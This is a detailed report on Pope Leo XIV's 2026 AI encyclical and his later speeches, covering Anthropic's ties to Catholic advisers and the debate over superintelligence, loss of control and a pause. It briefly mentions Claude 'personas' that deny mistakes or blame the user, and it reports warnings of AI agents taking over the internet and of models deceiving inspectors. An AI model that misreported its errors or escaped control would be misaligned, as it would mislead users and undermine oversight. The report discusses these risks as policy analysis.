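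Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May, so these last meetings probably came too late to change much of it. They also covered subjects he was already talking about, such as children, jobs and inequality. Politico does not report that anyone raised the control of advanced AI.

### How Anthropic came to be on the platform

Anthropic approached the Church by asking Catholics for advice. In October 2025 Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, received an email introducing him to Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its research into what happens inside AI models. Olah is an atheist, but he was "looking for Catholic voices" on ethical questions, Camosy told Religion News Service. Camosy contacted Brian Green, the ethicist at Santa Clara University, who visited the company in December with Father Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest and former engineer.

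More meetings followed, including one in the spring with about 15 Christian leaders. They discussed the "personas" that can exist within Claude, Anthropic's AI model, some of which deny their mistakes or blame the user. One suggestion was to offer Claude something like confession, since Green thought internet text taught it little about forgiveness. These conversations concerned control in a practical sense, because the staff wanted Claude to keep behaving well, but they took place with theologians in California. The head of AI and Faith, which advises technology companies, recalled in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that staff told him the questions had become "too big for us".

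In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution", its central statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The company credited Green, McGuire and Tighe among the outside commenters. Tighe, a serving Vatican official, had also co-written *Antiqua et Nova*, which sets out Church teaching on AI. In March a group of Catholic scholars led by Camosy filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the American government over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

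Nobody has said publicly who proposed inviting Olah to the encyclical's presentation. National Catholic Reporter (2026) found the reason for the invitation unclear and noted that Anthropic had never signed the Rome Call. Green suggested that the company's work with religious leaders may have been a factor. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI*, described the invitation as part of the Vatican's decade-long effort to hold a dialogue with Silicon Valley. According to *Why the Vatican Invited Anthropic to the Pope’s AI Encyclical Presentation* (2026), contacts may have intensified around the international summits on AI safety, but the article relies on unnamed "journalistic sources". Tighe is the most obvious link between the company and the Vatican, but there is no evidence that the invitation came through him.

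### Olah's speech

On 25 May Leo became the first pope to present an encyclical in person. Olah shared the platform with three cardinals and two theologians and addressed the pope directly. Anthropic (2026) published Olah's remarks in full.

Olah began by saying that every frontier lab, "including Anthropic", works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the front of research, along with geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. He therefore wanted outsiders to insist on safety and tell the labs when they were failing. A company racing its rivals may release a system before it knows how to control it, though Olah did not spell out that danger. He asked for critics but did not mention laws or limits.

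Olah then explained that engineers design every part of an aeroplane, whereas AI models "are grown" and remain partly mysterious to the people who train them. Campaigners start from the same fact when they argue that nobody can verify what an advanced system is trying to do. Olah instead compared a model to a fictional character brought to life, and said the choice of character was a question for religion, philosophy and society at large. This assumes that developers can reliably give a model the character they choose, which is much of what the campaigners doubt.

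He then named three questions on which he thought the world most needed to hear from the Church. The first was the duty to the global poor. He saw "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale, and said that supporting the displaced workers would be a moral imperative. He thought sharing AI's gains with the rest of the world would be even harder, because a few wealthy nations dominate its development and no mechanism exists for spreading the benefits. The second was how people and families could flourish alongside AI when parents already worry about their children's minds. Both questions would arise even if AI systems were fully under their operators' control.

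The third was what AI models are. Olah said that his team keeps finding things that are "mysterious, even unsettling". He mentioned structures that mirror results from neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He did not know what this meant. His examples raise the question of whether a model has anything like an inner life. None involved a model deceiving its makers or resisting correction, so "unsettling" does not seem to have been a warning about dangerous machines. Such research could also help people control AI by letting them spot bad behaviour before it does harm, but Olah did not make that case to the pope.

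Two of his points, about incentives and about how little developers understand their models, bear indirectly on control. He did not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction, and he made none of the campaigners' five requests. Few people in AI have had a better opportunity to warn a pope publicly about the danger, though a warning in the speech would have come too late to change the encyclical.

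Olah also disagreed with the document he was helping to present. Leo had written that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" and cannot judge good and evil. National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026) contrasted this with Olah's remarks about introspection and called the difference extraordinary for a Vatican event, where speakers usually agree.

### What the invitation signified

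Before the launch, a senior Vatican source told National Catholic Reporter (2026) that "we haven't usually invited someone from the outside". The source called the invitation a sign that the Vatican wanted to take a fuller part in existing dialogues about AI. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the secretary of state, said at the presentation that the Church wanted to listen to people who "are directly involved in this transformation", according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026).

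Leo thanked Olah for coming and accepted what he called Olah's invitation "to walk together". He promised only to listen and talk, and he spoke of "our differences" without naming them. Some listeners misheard "walk together" as "work together", and people joked online that the pope was becoming an investor in Anthropic.

Marcelo Suárez-Orozco, of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, gave Science Friday another explanation. He said earlier encyclicals had often dealt with matters that were mainly the responsibility of governments, but private companies were now engineering the future. On this reading, Leo put Olah on the platform to show that private companies hold the power.

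People who did not speak for the Vatican gave the plainest denials that Leo was endorsing Anthropic. Father Ricky Manalo, who has written a handbook on AI for Catholics, warned against treating the invitation as a blessing. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, compared it to a papal audience with a head of state. Boyd's organisation wants a ban on superintelligence and might have been expected to object, but he told Winfield and colleagues that Anthropic had shown goodwill and integrity, though it was taking on "an enormous risk and responsibility".

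### The dispute over company influence

In late 2025, Levin claimed that large technology companies were flooding into the Vatican to win the pope over to their own priorities for AI and AGI. Hart thought this was hard to verify because such meetings are secretive, but credible given the known contacts under Francis. Politico reported five months later that companies had sent people to Rome through embassies and Catholic intermediaries, which supports part of Levin's claim. Its account does not show how many came or that any of them urged Leo to take a relaxed view of AGI. Levin was also competing with the companies for the Vatican's attention, so his word "flooding" warrants some caution.

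Critics of the invitation worried that Anthropic would gain legitimacy whatever Leo wrote, which some called "pope-washing". Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor who chairs the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its decisions, said the partnership made him nervous. He said he had "no doubt" that AI companies would love to use religious communities to make their work look ethical. Anthropic had a lot to gain, since it was worth about $900 billion, was fighting the Trump administration in court, and sells Claude partly on its reputation for safety.

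Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, feared that Olah's appearance might amount to endorsing the idea that superintelligent AI is acceptable as long as people can understand what it is thinking, when "we still don't know how to control these systems". Olah's field is the study of what models are thinking, and a pope who became convinced that this research was the answer might see less need for a pause or a ban. Leo did not say anything of the kind at the launch, but Harris had identified how a company with a sincere interest in safety could weaken the campaigners' case more than a careless one could.

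Defenders of the invitation thought the Church had to deal with the people building AI. Father Andrea Ciucci, the chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "those who create the technology also have to bear responsibility" (*Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical*, 2026). McGuire said industry leaders saw something in their work that concerned or even frightened them, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to refuse the partnership they had asked for. Camosy expected Olah's presence to give the encyclical credibility in Silicon Valley.

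McGuire had advised Anthropic and Camosy had organised the brief in its support, so neither was a neutral judge. Green, who had also advised the company, recalled that he and his colleagues had worked with Google and other companies on ethics materials in 2018, and that the effort did not always seem to make a difference. But Anna Rowlands, one of the theologians on the platform, called the Vatican's decade of talks with the industry productive in an article for Durham University (2026). She also pointed out that Leo launched his text in the presence of the industry it criticised.

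It is difficult to tell whether the companies changed what Leo wrote, because Vatican officials declined to say who had contributed. The Philadelphia Inquirer saw a trace of Anthropic in a passage saying that developers build a framework within which AI "grows", since the company uses the same language. But the metaphor is common. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book against building superintelligence, so Leo's drafters could equally have picked it up from the industry's opponents. The absence of AGI from the encyclical is equally weak evidence of company pressure, because observers had expected Leo to leave out existential risk back in December, before the spring meetings.

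The encyclical's criticism of technology companies is the best evidence that they did not get what they wanted. Leo condemned the concentration of power and data in a few private hands and called for "robust legal frameworks" and "independent oversight". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development, told The Verge that he welcomed the criticism but wanted more. The call for regulation would have displeased some companies more than others. Anthropic, for example, favours AI regulation and had given $20 million to a political group that backs candidates who support it.

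Another of Leo's points is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's interests. He wrote that making AI "more moral" is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral. Anthropic had published a constitution for Claude four months earlier. Ascension Press' *5 Key Paragraphs from Pope Leo XIV’s Magnifica Humanitas* applied the passage to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because each decides in private what its models will refuse and recommend.

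## What Leo XIV's encyclical says about superintelligence and control

Leo XIV had talked about AI for a year before he signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, and his concerns changed little in that time. In his first official address, two days after his election in May 2025, he said that "developments in the field of artificial intelligence" posed new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour (Umphrey 2026, *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence*). The next month he asked executives and academics meeting in Rome to judge AI by an "ethical criterion" that covers people's intellectual and spiritual well-being as well as their material comfort. He also warned them about harm to children's "intellectual and neurological development" and about people misusing AI for selfish gain or "to foment conflict and aggression", according to First Things' *Why the Catholic Church's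 Voice on AI Could Be the Most Consequential*.

Leo brought up money and power just as often. In his first interview as pope, he complained of "extremely rich people" who invest in AI and ignore "the value of human beings and humanity". In December 2025 he asked an AI conference in Rome how to keep the technology from merely helping a few people to "accumulate wealth and power". Both remarks appear in *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, by PauseAI, a group with members in 15 countries that campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development.

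In these passages, Leo worried about what powerful people would do with AI and how it would affect children. He did not mention AGI, superintelligence or a machine its makers could not control.

### The words in the text

Leo signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date fits the encyclical, which compares AI throughout to the upheaval of industrialisation. In 1891 the danger was that factory owners would mistreat their workers. Nobody feared that the factories would slip out of their owners' control, so a pope who starts from that comparison is likely to look first at who owns AI and who suffers from it.

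*Magnifica Humanitas* is also the first encyclical written in English, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*. This helps anyone arguing about its exact wording, since the English phrases are not a translator's choices.

The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the encyclical's 82 pages, as Field reported on the day of the launch. Levin noticed that catastrophic risk is also missing, so the Church's most authoritative text on AI has less on these subjects than the lower-ranking *Antiqua et Nova*. People around the Vatican were familiar with the word "superintelligence". Benanti had used it in the first lines of his December article to describe an era "defined by the pursuit of 'superintelligence'".

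Leo came closest to discussing superintelligence when he compared machines with people. He acknowledged that AI systems "often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity", but wrote that they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. This concedes little, since a pocket calculator is also faster than people. His point about wisdom does no more than *Antiqua et Nova* did to answer the campaigners' argument, because a lack of wisdom would hardly make a capable system safer.

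Leo's concern about control is that a few people have too much of it over AI. "Those who control AI will impose their own moral vision", he warned, and that vision will become the "invisible infrastructure" of the systems everyone else uses. Campaigners fear instead that nobody will be able to control AI well enough. Both dangers could be real, since a company might hold great power over the public until it lost control of its own system. But they call for different remedies, because spreading control among more people would address Leo's concern without making an uncontrollable system any easier to control.

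Another line that sounds like a warning about AI in particular, "Never has humanity had such power over itself", comes from Francis's *Laudato Si'* (2015), where it referred to nuclear energy, biotechnology, information technology and the knowledge of DNA. PauseAI quoted Leo's use of the line to show that he considered AI different in kind from earlier technologies. This line too is about people having a dangerous amount of power.

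Leo was fairly restrained about transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. Levin approved of his criticising "unhealthy forms" of it "without a blanket condemnation". Leo denied that today's AI is conscious, but Levin thought he had avoided ruling out that future models might suffer. Will Jones, who runs religious outreach for FLI, had hoped for something much harsher on transhumanism. His essay *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, written before the encyclical came out, urged the Church to lead the world in "pronouncing the evil of the transhumanist vision".

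Few campaigners quoted what may be the most useful passage for them, in which Leo wrote that the long-term effects of new technologies are hard to judge because the technologies are not yet fully predictable. Their argument could start there, because a developer who cannot predict what a system will do cannot honestly promise to keep it under control. However, Leo was writing about new technologies in general, and the Holy See's diplomats later used the passage only to argue for scientific assessment.

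### What "disarming" AI means

Leo's most quoted demand was to disarm AI. He wanted this in addition to laws and independent oversight, because "merely regulating it is insufficient". He explained that disarming AI "does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity".

The context suggests that "dominating humanity" refers to some people using AI to dominate others. In paragraph 110, Leo described a race for "geopolitical or commercial dominance", in which the competitors are governments and companies. Taken alone, the phrase "dominating humanity" could pass for campaign material, and PauseAI put it directly under its headline.

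Leo explained the word "disarmed" at the launch, where Anthropic's Christopher Olah also spoke. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he admitted that the word was strong and said he had chosen it deliberately to get people's attention. He said AI had to be freed from ways of thinking that turn it into "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", which implies that someone is using it. He had reached this view after hearing about algorithms that block people's access to healthcare, jobs and security on the basis of prejudiced data, and about decisions made without the people they affect. These complaints are about systems that work more or less as their owners intend, or that fail in ordinary ways.

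He also came closer to the campaigners when he spoke about weapons. He said "very troubling voices" had told him of increasingly autonomous weapons that are "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". He may have meant that operators cannot direct these weapons once they are in use, or that no law can restrain the states that buy them. If he meant the first, he was describing a loss of control that has already begun, whereas *Antiqua et Nova* said only that control "may" diminish. But he said this in a speech, was repeating what others had told him, and was talking only about weapons.

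Leo said that the Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament because any great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control", and that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone. Nuclear disarmament means scrapping the warheads and keeping the power stations. By analogy, disarming AI would mean keeping the technology while giving up the weapons, the exclusion and the race for dominance.

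Campaigners doubt that anyone could divide superintelligence in this way, because they think an uncontrollable system would be dangerous even if it were built to cure cancer. The nuclear comparison does support their case in another respect, since rival powers have agreed to limit a technology that each wanted and have let inspectors check compliance. A treaty on superintelligence would depend on the same kind of agreement and inspection, although Leo did not mention this.

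"Disarming, however, is not enough", Leo told the audience. "We must build." He recalled rebuilding after the 2017 floods in northern Peru, when he was a missionary there, and the prophet Nehemiah, who gathered discouraged people to repair the walls of Jerusalem. "Let's not fear artificial intelligence", he said. Guru Sethupathy, who manages AI governance at a software company, told Field he was encouraged that the Vatican was "not against AI".

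### The call to slow down

In the encyclical, Leo called for "a more active political involvement" that would be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". PauseAI needed this line most, because the group exists to demand a halt.

Leo's reason for slowing down was that technology is growing faster than "awareness, norms, safeguards and institutions". That would be a good reason even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted, because schools, courts and labour laws would still need time to adapt. "Safeguards" could include technical protections against loss of control, but Leo did not single out that risk in the sentence, and the passages that readers quoted alongside it are mostly about jobs, inequality and concentrated power. He feared that without bold decisions many people would end up "surrounded by the machines and automated systems that have replaced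 them".

Leo also asked for less than a pause. A government "capable" of slowing things down might choose not to. "Things" could mean the training of new models, their use in offices and hospitals, or the pace of life in general. Unlike Tegmark in 2024, he did not name a technology to halt or a condition for starting again.

Francis had already written in *Laudato Si'* that "we do need to slow down and look at reality in a different way". Leo could have taken the idea of slowing down from Francis without help from AI campaigners. Leo added the role of politics. Many people in the industry argue that governments should not or cannot hold AI back, and campaigners can fairly cite the encyclical against them.

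### Rebuke or evasion

Within days, people who agreed about the danger of superintelligence were describing the encyclical in very different ways. In a comment in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter, Jones called it "a direct rebuke" of the leading companies' declared aim of building superintelligence. He also said that it "mirrors and champions" many principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI promotes.

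The word "direct" is hard to defend because Leo never named the goal of building superintelligence. A company could accept his main criticisms and still plan to build a superintelligence, as long as it promised independent oversight, fair sharing of the benefits and no use in war. Leo gave such a company many duties but did not say that superintelligence itself was too dangerous to build.

A milder version of Jones's claim has better support. Leo compared AI with the Tower of Babel, and condemned any grandiose project that "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency and aspires to reach heaven without God's blessing". Some executives talk about superintelligence in roughly those terms. But when Leo described what he called the "Babel syndrome", he listed the worship of profit, a uniformity that erases differences, and the pretence that data can capture a whole person. These are faults of the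 present industry, whether or not it builds superintelligence.

FLI's newsletter introduced the encyclical with the words "Humanity must never be replaced or surpassed", in quotation marks. Leo probably meant that nothing should replace human beings or rank above them in worth, since he accepted that machines already surpass people in some abilities. A Catholic could apply that principle to superintelligence, as Jones did, but would be going beyond what Leo wrote. If "surpassed" did refer to ability, the sentence would rule out superintelligence permanently, whereas FLI's own Statement called for a ban that would end once certain conditions were met.

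PauseAI was more careful in one way, since it did not claim that Leo had backed a pause or a ban, but its article overstated what he wrote in places. It reported that he "expressed alarm" at the pace of development, which he called "remarkable" in paragraph 98. It also reported that he called on the chief executives of AI companies to end their race. Leo criticised the race but did not address that demand to them. The article ends by asking readers to sign the call for a ban on superintelligence, and a hurried reader might well think the pope had asked for the same thing.

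Others were disappointed, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had welcomed Leo's criticism of the companies. He told Field that he wished the encyclical, which mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, took the possibility of both "more seriously".

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that Leo had relied on "traditional academia/civil society talking points" and was not engaged with "where AI is headed". He argued that the encyclical "dodges in the deepest sense" by denying that AI really thinks or learns.

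Leo denied that AI systems understand what they produce, and he did not forecast what they might be able to do in five or ten years. But he expected them to replace enough workers to leave many people poor and stranded, so he must have thought they would become highly capable. The weakness is that he considered how their growing ability would affect employment and political power, but did not ask whether people could still correct or switch off a system that could do most of their work.

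Brian Boyd, Jones's colleague at FLI, aptly described the encyclical to Field as "more of a call to arms than a specific set of marching orders". Leo asked for "adequate regulatory tools" to restrain technological power but, as Field noted, did not endorse any particular proposal.

### The case for leaving AGI out

Several of the encyclical's defenders thought that critics had mistaken its subject. "It's not about AI", Sister Susan Francois, of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, told Field. "It's about protecting the human person in the age of AI." The theologian Anna Rowlands had made a similar point at the launch. She said in *Address by Anna Rowlands* (2026) that Leo was asking what it means to be "a flourishing human being" in the age of AI. She said he was warning of a "culture of power" that is changing work, family, education and politics, and that he wanted people to judge technology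 by what it contributes to social and ethical progress.

A text about the human person can also outlast the technology that prompted it. In *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, the legal scholar Su (2026) described the encyclical as restating what the Church has taught for thousands of years, that God made human beings in his own image, with bodies, relationships, feelings and a conscience. Catholics still cite *Rerum Novarum* after 135 years. People already dispute what "AGI" means, and the term may look as dated in 2060 as "information superhighway" does now. A pope who based his first encyclical on a forecast of AGI's arrival could embarrass his successors.

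Leo also said at the launch that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace the experts. Since the experts disagree about AGI, this gave him a reason to leave the matter to them. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, expected elected leaders to deal with AGI and did not need the pope's letter to be "all things for all people".

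The most common argument was that AI already affects who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and that the people affected cannot wait for the debate about superintelligence to finish. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made this argument most sharply. It complained that American policymakers, influenced by wealthy foundations, were "obsessing over science fiction" about rogue AGI while neglecting "slow, accumulative risks happening right now".

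"Science fiction" is too dismissive a label for a risk that the European Union's code of practice already covers. The point about accumulating risks is stronger, and it doesn't depend on dismissing AGI. Aaron Fulkerson, the chief executive of a data security company, told Field that the world was "sleepwalking" towards dependence on one or two AI laboratories for the thinking that every industry needs. Field recalled that a fault at a single security firm, CrowdStrike, had disrupted banks, hospitals and airlines around the world. If an economy cannot run without certain systems, people have lost much of their ability to refuse them. This is close to the passive loss of control that safety researchers describe, so Leo's attention to concentrated power may cover more of their concern than the missing words suggest.

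### How campaigners can answer

Campaigners can acknowledge all of the present harms and still reply that superintelligence may arrive soon, in which case an encyclical that will still read well in a hundred years is little comfort. In an essay written before the encyclical, Jones asked Leo to extend his own arguments to the technology that "we appear to be approaching". If machines threaten human dignity by pushing people out of work, a machine meant to outdo people at everything would threaten it far more. Two weeks after the encyclical's launch, the Future of Life Institute warned of "a runaway to superintelligence that could threaten our shared human future".

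Earlier Church documents also suggest that a social encyclical can discuss such dangers. *Laudato Si'* is a social encyclical, and much of it describes what scientists expected to happen to the climate. In it, Francis wrote that "doomsday predictions can no longer be met with irony or disdain". *Antiqua et Nova* discusses AGI and existential risk in a few cautious paragraphs, without committing the Church to a timetable. Leo could have repeated those paragraphs. He could also have warned in general terms against building anything that people cannot correct or stop, which would have avoided the disputed vocabulary and would not have become dated.

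Francis could report a scientific consensus on the climate. Leo had none to report on superintelligence, but the experts' disagreement is itself a reasonable basis for a pope to urge caution.

Some of Leo's demands would help with both kinds of danger. Independent inspectors who can examine a company's models for discrimination could also examine them for signs of deception, if they were given the task and the expertise. Campaigners and their critics compete more directly for attention, money and legislators' time. How much of these superintelligence deserves depends largely on how soon it might arrive. Levin thought the Church had only a few years, and he wanted a second encyclical. Leo returned to the subject later that year, but in speeches and answers to reporters.

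## Leo XIV on catastrophic AI risk and a pause, July to September 2026

Leo's main statements on AI in the summer of 2026 mostly repeated the encyclical, until a reporter asked him on 28 September whether AI might wipe out humanity. His answer went further than anything in the encyclical, but he gave it on a plane without preparation, and he did not call for a pause.

The first of these statements was a greeting to AI for Good, a UN-backed conference in Geneva. *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026) assured participants that the Holy See was open to dialogue at an "epochal turning point". Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the secretary of state, signed the text on the pope's behalf, and it introduced a video about the encyclical.

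Parolin wrote in the message that troubling accounts of "the loss of human agency in critical areas" had helped to prompt the encyclical. His footnote cites Leo's speech at the launch in May, where Leo complained about people losing their say to a system that somebody else runs. That is a different problem from the campaigners' fear of a system nobody can stop, though the phrase sounds similar. The message contains no request to slow or halt anything.

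### The companies' call and Trump's reply

In September the heads of the leading AI companies began to say publicly much of what campaigners had been telling the Vatican. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves. A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

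Amodei worried about active loss of control, and warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The same month, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported that the executives also asked for stronger safeguards and government-backed oversight. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) said it was unclear how much they would hold back.

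President Trump rejected the warnings within a day, saying they were exaggerated and blaming "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 14 September he called the risks a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy". He also said he would be a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to The Vindicator's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026).

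After that weekend, Leo was bound to sound as if he were taking sides even if he only repeated his usual remarks about AI. He was scheduled to give two speeches on the subject the following week.

### The Academy of Sciences, 24 September

Leo received the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the body that Levin had hoped would study AGI, during its plenary session on the future of science. In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, Leo XIV (2026) began by saying that AI and related tools give people reason to hope for "a brighter future", and he listed benefits in medicine, food, energy and the study of the universe.

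He then turned to the risks, beginning with surveillance, manipulation and discrimination. He said that sophisticated cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons may bring "new dangers to security and international peace" if people develop or use them without adequate safeguards and human oversight. He also mentioned the energy and water that AI consumes. Each of these points had already appeared in the encyclical, which he cited by paragraph number. He did not list AI escaping human control among the risks, and he did not discuss the companies' slowdown, then twelve days old, in these passages.

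The part of the speech most useful to campaigners was about the climate. Leo told the scientists that people cannot wait until disaster has struck and need to move "from emergency response to prevention". He wanted researchers to consider "from the outset" what their scientific and technological choices might do to humanity. Campaigners make the same argument about superintelligence, and Leo's remarks were closer to their view than Francis's advice to Davos in 2025. Leo did not apply the argument to AI himself, but a campaigner could fairly do so because his wording covers technology in general.

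The same afternoon, the Pakistani newspaper The News International published *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026). The article quotes no remark by Leo about an apocalypse or the end of humanity. Its strongest quotation is the one about new dangers to peace, but it leaves out both the weapons he was talking about and his condition about missing safeguards. The article also describes him as urging global leaders to "govern wisely". In the speech, he told an audience of scientists that as humanity's power grows, so must its capacity to govern wisely.

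The article quotes Paolo Benanti, the friar who had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. When Reuters asked him about the slowdown, he replied that "this is not happening on day zero for the Holy See", presumably meaning that the Vatican had been thinking about AI long before the chief executives spoke up. He also said that AI could change society on a scale that is "very hard to predict". In the published quotations, he neither backs the companies' proposal nor repeats his own call for a ban.

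### UNESCO, 25 September

The next day, in Paris, Leo made the first papal visit in 46 years to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In his speech there, he invited his listeners to think of the organisation as a place where humanity reflects on itself, its history and its future (Leo XIV, 2026, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*).

Leo's main complaint at UNESCO was about how people value one another. He said people now call machines intelligent while "we struggle to recognize the inalienable dignity of human persons". He warned of a "process of dehumanization" in which a person's worth depends on efficiency and productivity. He defended the unborn, migrants, the elderly, people with disabilities and others "arrogantly excluded as unproductive", according to The Tablet's *At UNESCO, Pope Laments Paradox of Celebrating Artificial Intellegence* (2026). He also said AI can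 amplify misinformation. Stanciuc's *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (2026) highlights his argument that AI can correlate data but cannot answer what life means.

McLellan (2026), in *Landing in Paris, Pope Leo says AI must serve, not dominate humanity*, set the speech against an "exploding" debate over regulation led by technology executives. Leo and the executives were discussing different things. The dehumanisation Leo described can happen without powerful machines, wherever employers and officials measure people by their output. His argument gave no hint of the worries about extinction then in the news from California.

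### The question on the plane

On the evening of Monday 28 September, Leo flew from Metz to Rome and took questions from more than 80 journalists for 23 minutes. Besides AI, they asked about sexual abuse in the Church, housing in Spain, Europe's far right and France's new law on assisted dying, so AI got only a few minutes. The Vatican's website has the press conference in Italian and French, but *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (Holy See, 2026) records Leo saying that he would start in English, so the English quotations in the agency reports are very probably his own words.

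A journalist asked Leo whether he feared that AI might cause a catastrophe, or even the end of the human race, and what the United States and China should do to make their technology safe. The week before, Trump had received President Xi Jinping in Washington, and Xi had said that AI must stay "always under human control". The two had agreed to explore a way of notifying each other about AI incidents that affect national security, Winfield reported.

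Leo said that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but he thought that the concerns of "many of the experts, specialists in AI" deserved to be taken seriously. He did not think they were "fake news" meant to bring about some financial or other benefit, "as some have said".

Leo did not name Trump, but Winfield read the remark as contradicting him. In substance it did, since Trump had called the same concerns a hoax. The mention of financial benefit applies at least as well to critics who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to promote their products. Leo rejected that suspicion too, at least as a general explanation. This was a real concession to the safety campaigners, who hear the accusation from people otherwise close to the pope's views on inequality and corporate power.

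He then mentioned something he had read that day about the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who he said "claims that he has found some way" of building guardrails into AI yet wants "no limits placed and no government regulation". Leo objected to a company vouching for its own safety measures while resisting outside rules, which is consistent with the encyclical's demand for independent oversight. He offered no opinion on whether the guardrails would work.

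"We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen", he said. He wanted political leaders to meet with the leaders of AI and with social organisations and associations, and to discuss both present developments and "what could be down the road". He added that closing our eyes was probably not the most responsible approach. He gave no specific advice to Washington or Beijing.

Finally, Leo mentioned the Vatican's commission on AI and said that many people from different fields had been in touch since the encyclical came out. The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Vatican was promoting "dialogue, study, investigation" so that AI never reaches "a point where it could destroy humanity" and never comes to "remove humanity from the conversation".

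### How much he conceded

The last remark is the most important in the exchange. *Antiqua et Nova* had attributed the fear of extinction to researchers, and the encyclical left it out. Here Leo spoke in his own voice of a point at which AI could destroy humanity, and treated avoiding that point as part of the Vatican's work. The journalist had raised the idea, but Leo could easily have moved on to jobs or dignity, as he had in Paris three days earlier.

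Leo did not say how AI might destroy humanity. Winfield's opening sentence says he spoke of AI "going rogue", but that phrase does not appear in the remarks she quotes. AI could also destroy humanity because people built or used it for harm, for example if a government put it in charge of nuclear weapons or someone used it to design a disease. "Remove humanity from the conversation" is even vaguer. It might refer to machines taking over decisions, or to a debate in which a few companies settle everyone's future. *Papst wegen KI "nicht in Panik"*, from the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, describes AI as pushing humanity out of the "Diskurs" (discourse), which does not clarify which meaning he intended.

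Leo gave no probability or date for an AI catastrophe. He may sleep at night because he thinks the danger is small or distant, or because he thinks it is serious but in God's hands. He did not mention AGI or say whether he thought anyone could build a superintelligence. The meeting he wanted had no host, agenda or deadline, and his "study" and "investigation" fall short of the formal scientific consultation on AGI that Levin had requested.

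Headlines simplified Leo's remarks in different ways. Mares (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV says he’s not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*, reported his warning that the experts deserve a hearing, but someone who read only the headline would think he had dismissed them. Leo again did not use the word "apocalypse". Dulle (2026), in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*, had a fairer headline because it added that "we can't just sit back". The headline of McLellan (2026), *Pope Leo says alarm over AI is not 'fake news'*, added that the pope "remains optimistic". That fits his speech to the scientists better than his answer on the plane, where he said he was calm and made no prediction.

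Euronews' *Pope Leo XIV calls for additional international AI safety guardrails* (2026) presented his wish for a meeting as a call for rules. In the answer that the agencies quoted, Leo used "guardrails" to refer to what Nvidia claimed to have invented. He does favour rules, and had asked for "robust legal frameworks" in May.

### A slowdown and a prohibition

Leo arguably raised the idea of slowing down before the chief executives did. Four days after Amodei's appeal, Wysocki (2026) wrote in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, an article in the Jesuit magazine America, that Leo had been talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium". Winfield likewise wrote that he had called for a slowdown in the encyclical. Such claims rest on his wish for political involvement "capable of slowing things down". That phrase supports "slowdown" reasonably well but "pause" poorly,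 because he did not ask anyone to stop.

By mid-September the companies were asking for something more definite than the pope had, and campaigners wanted more than either.

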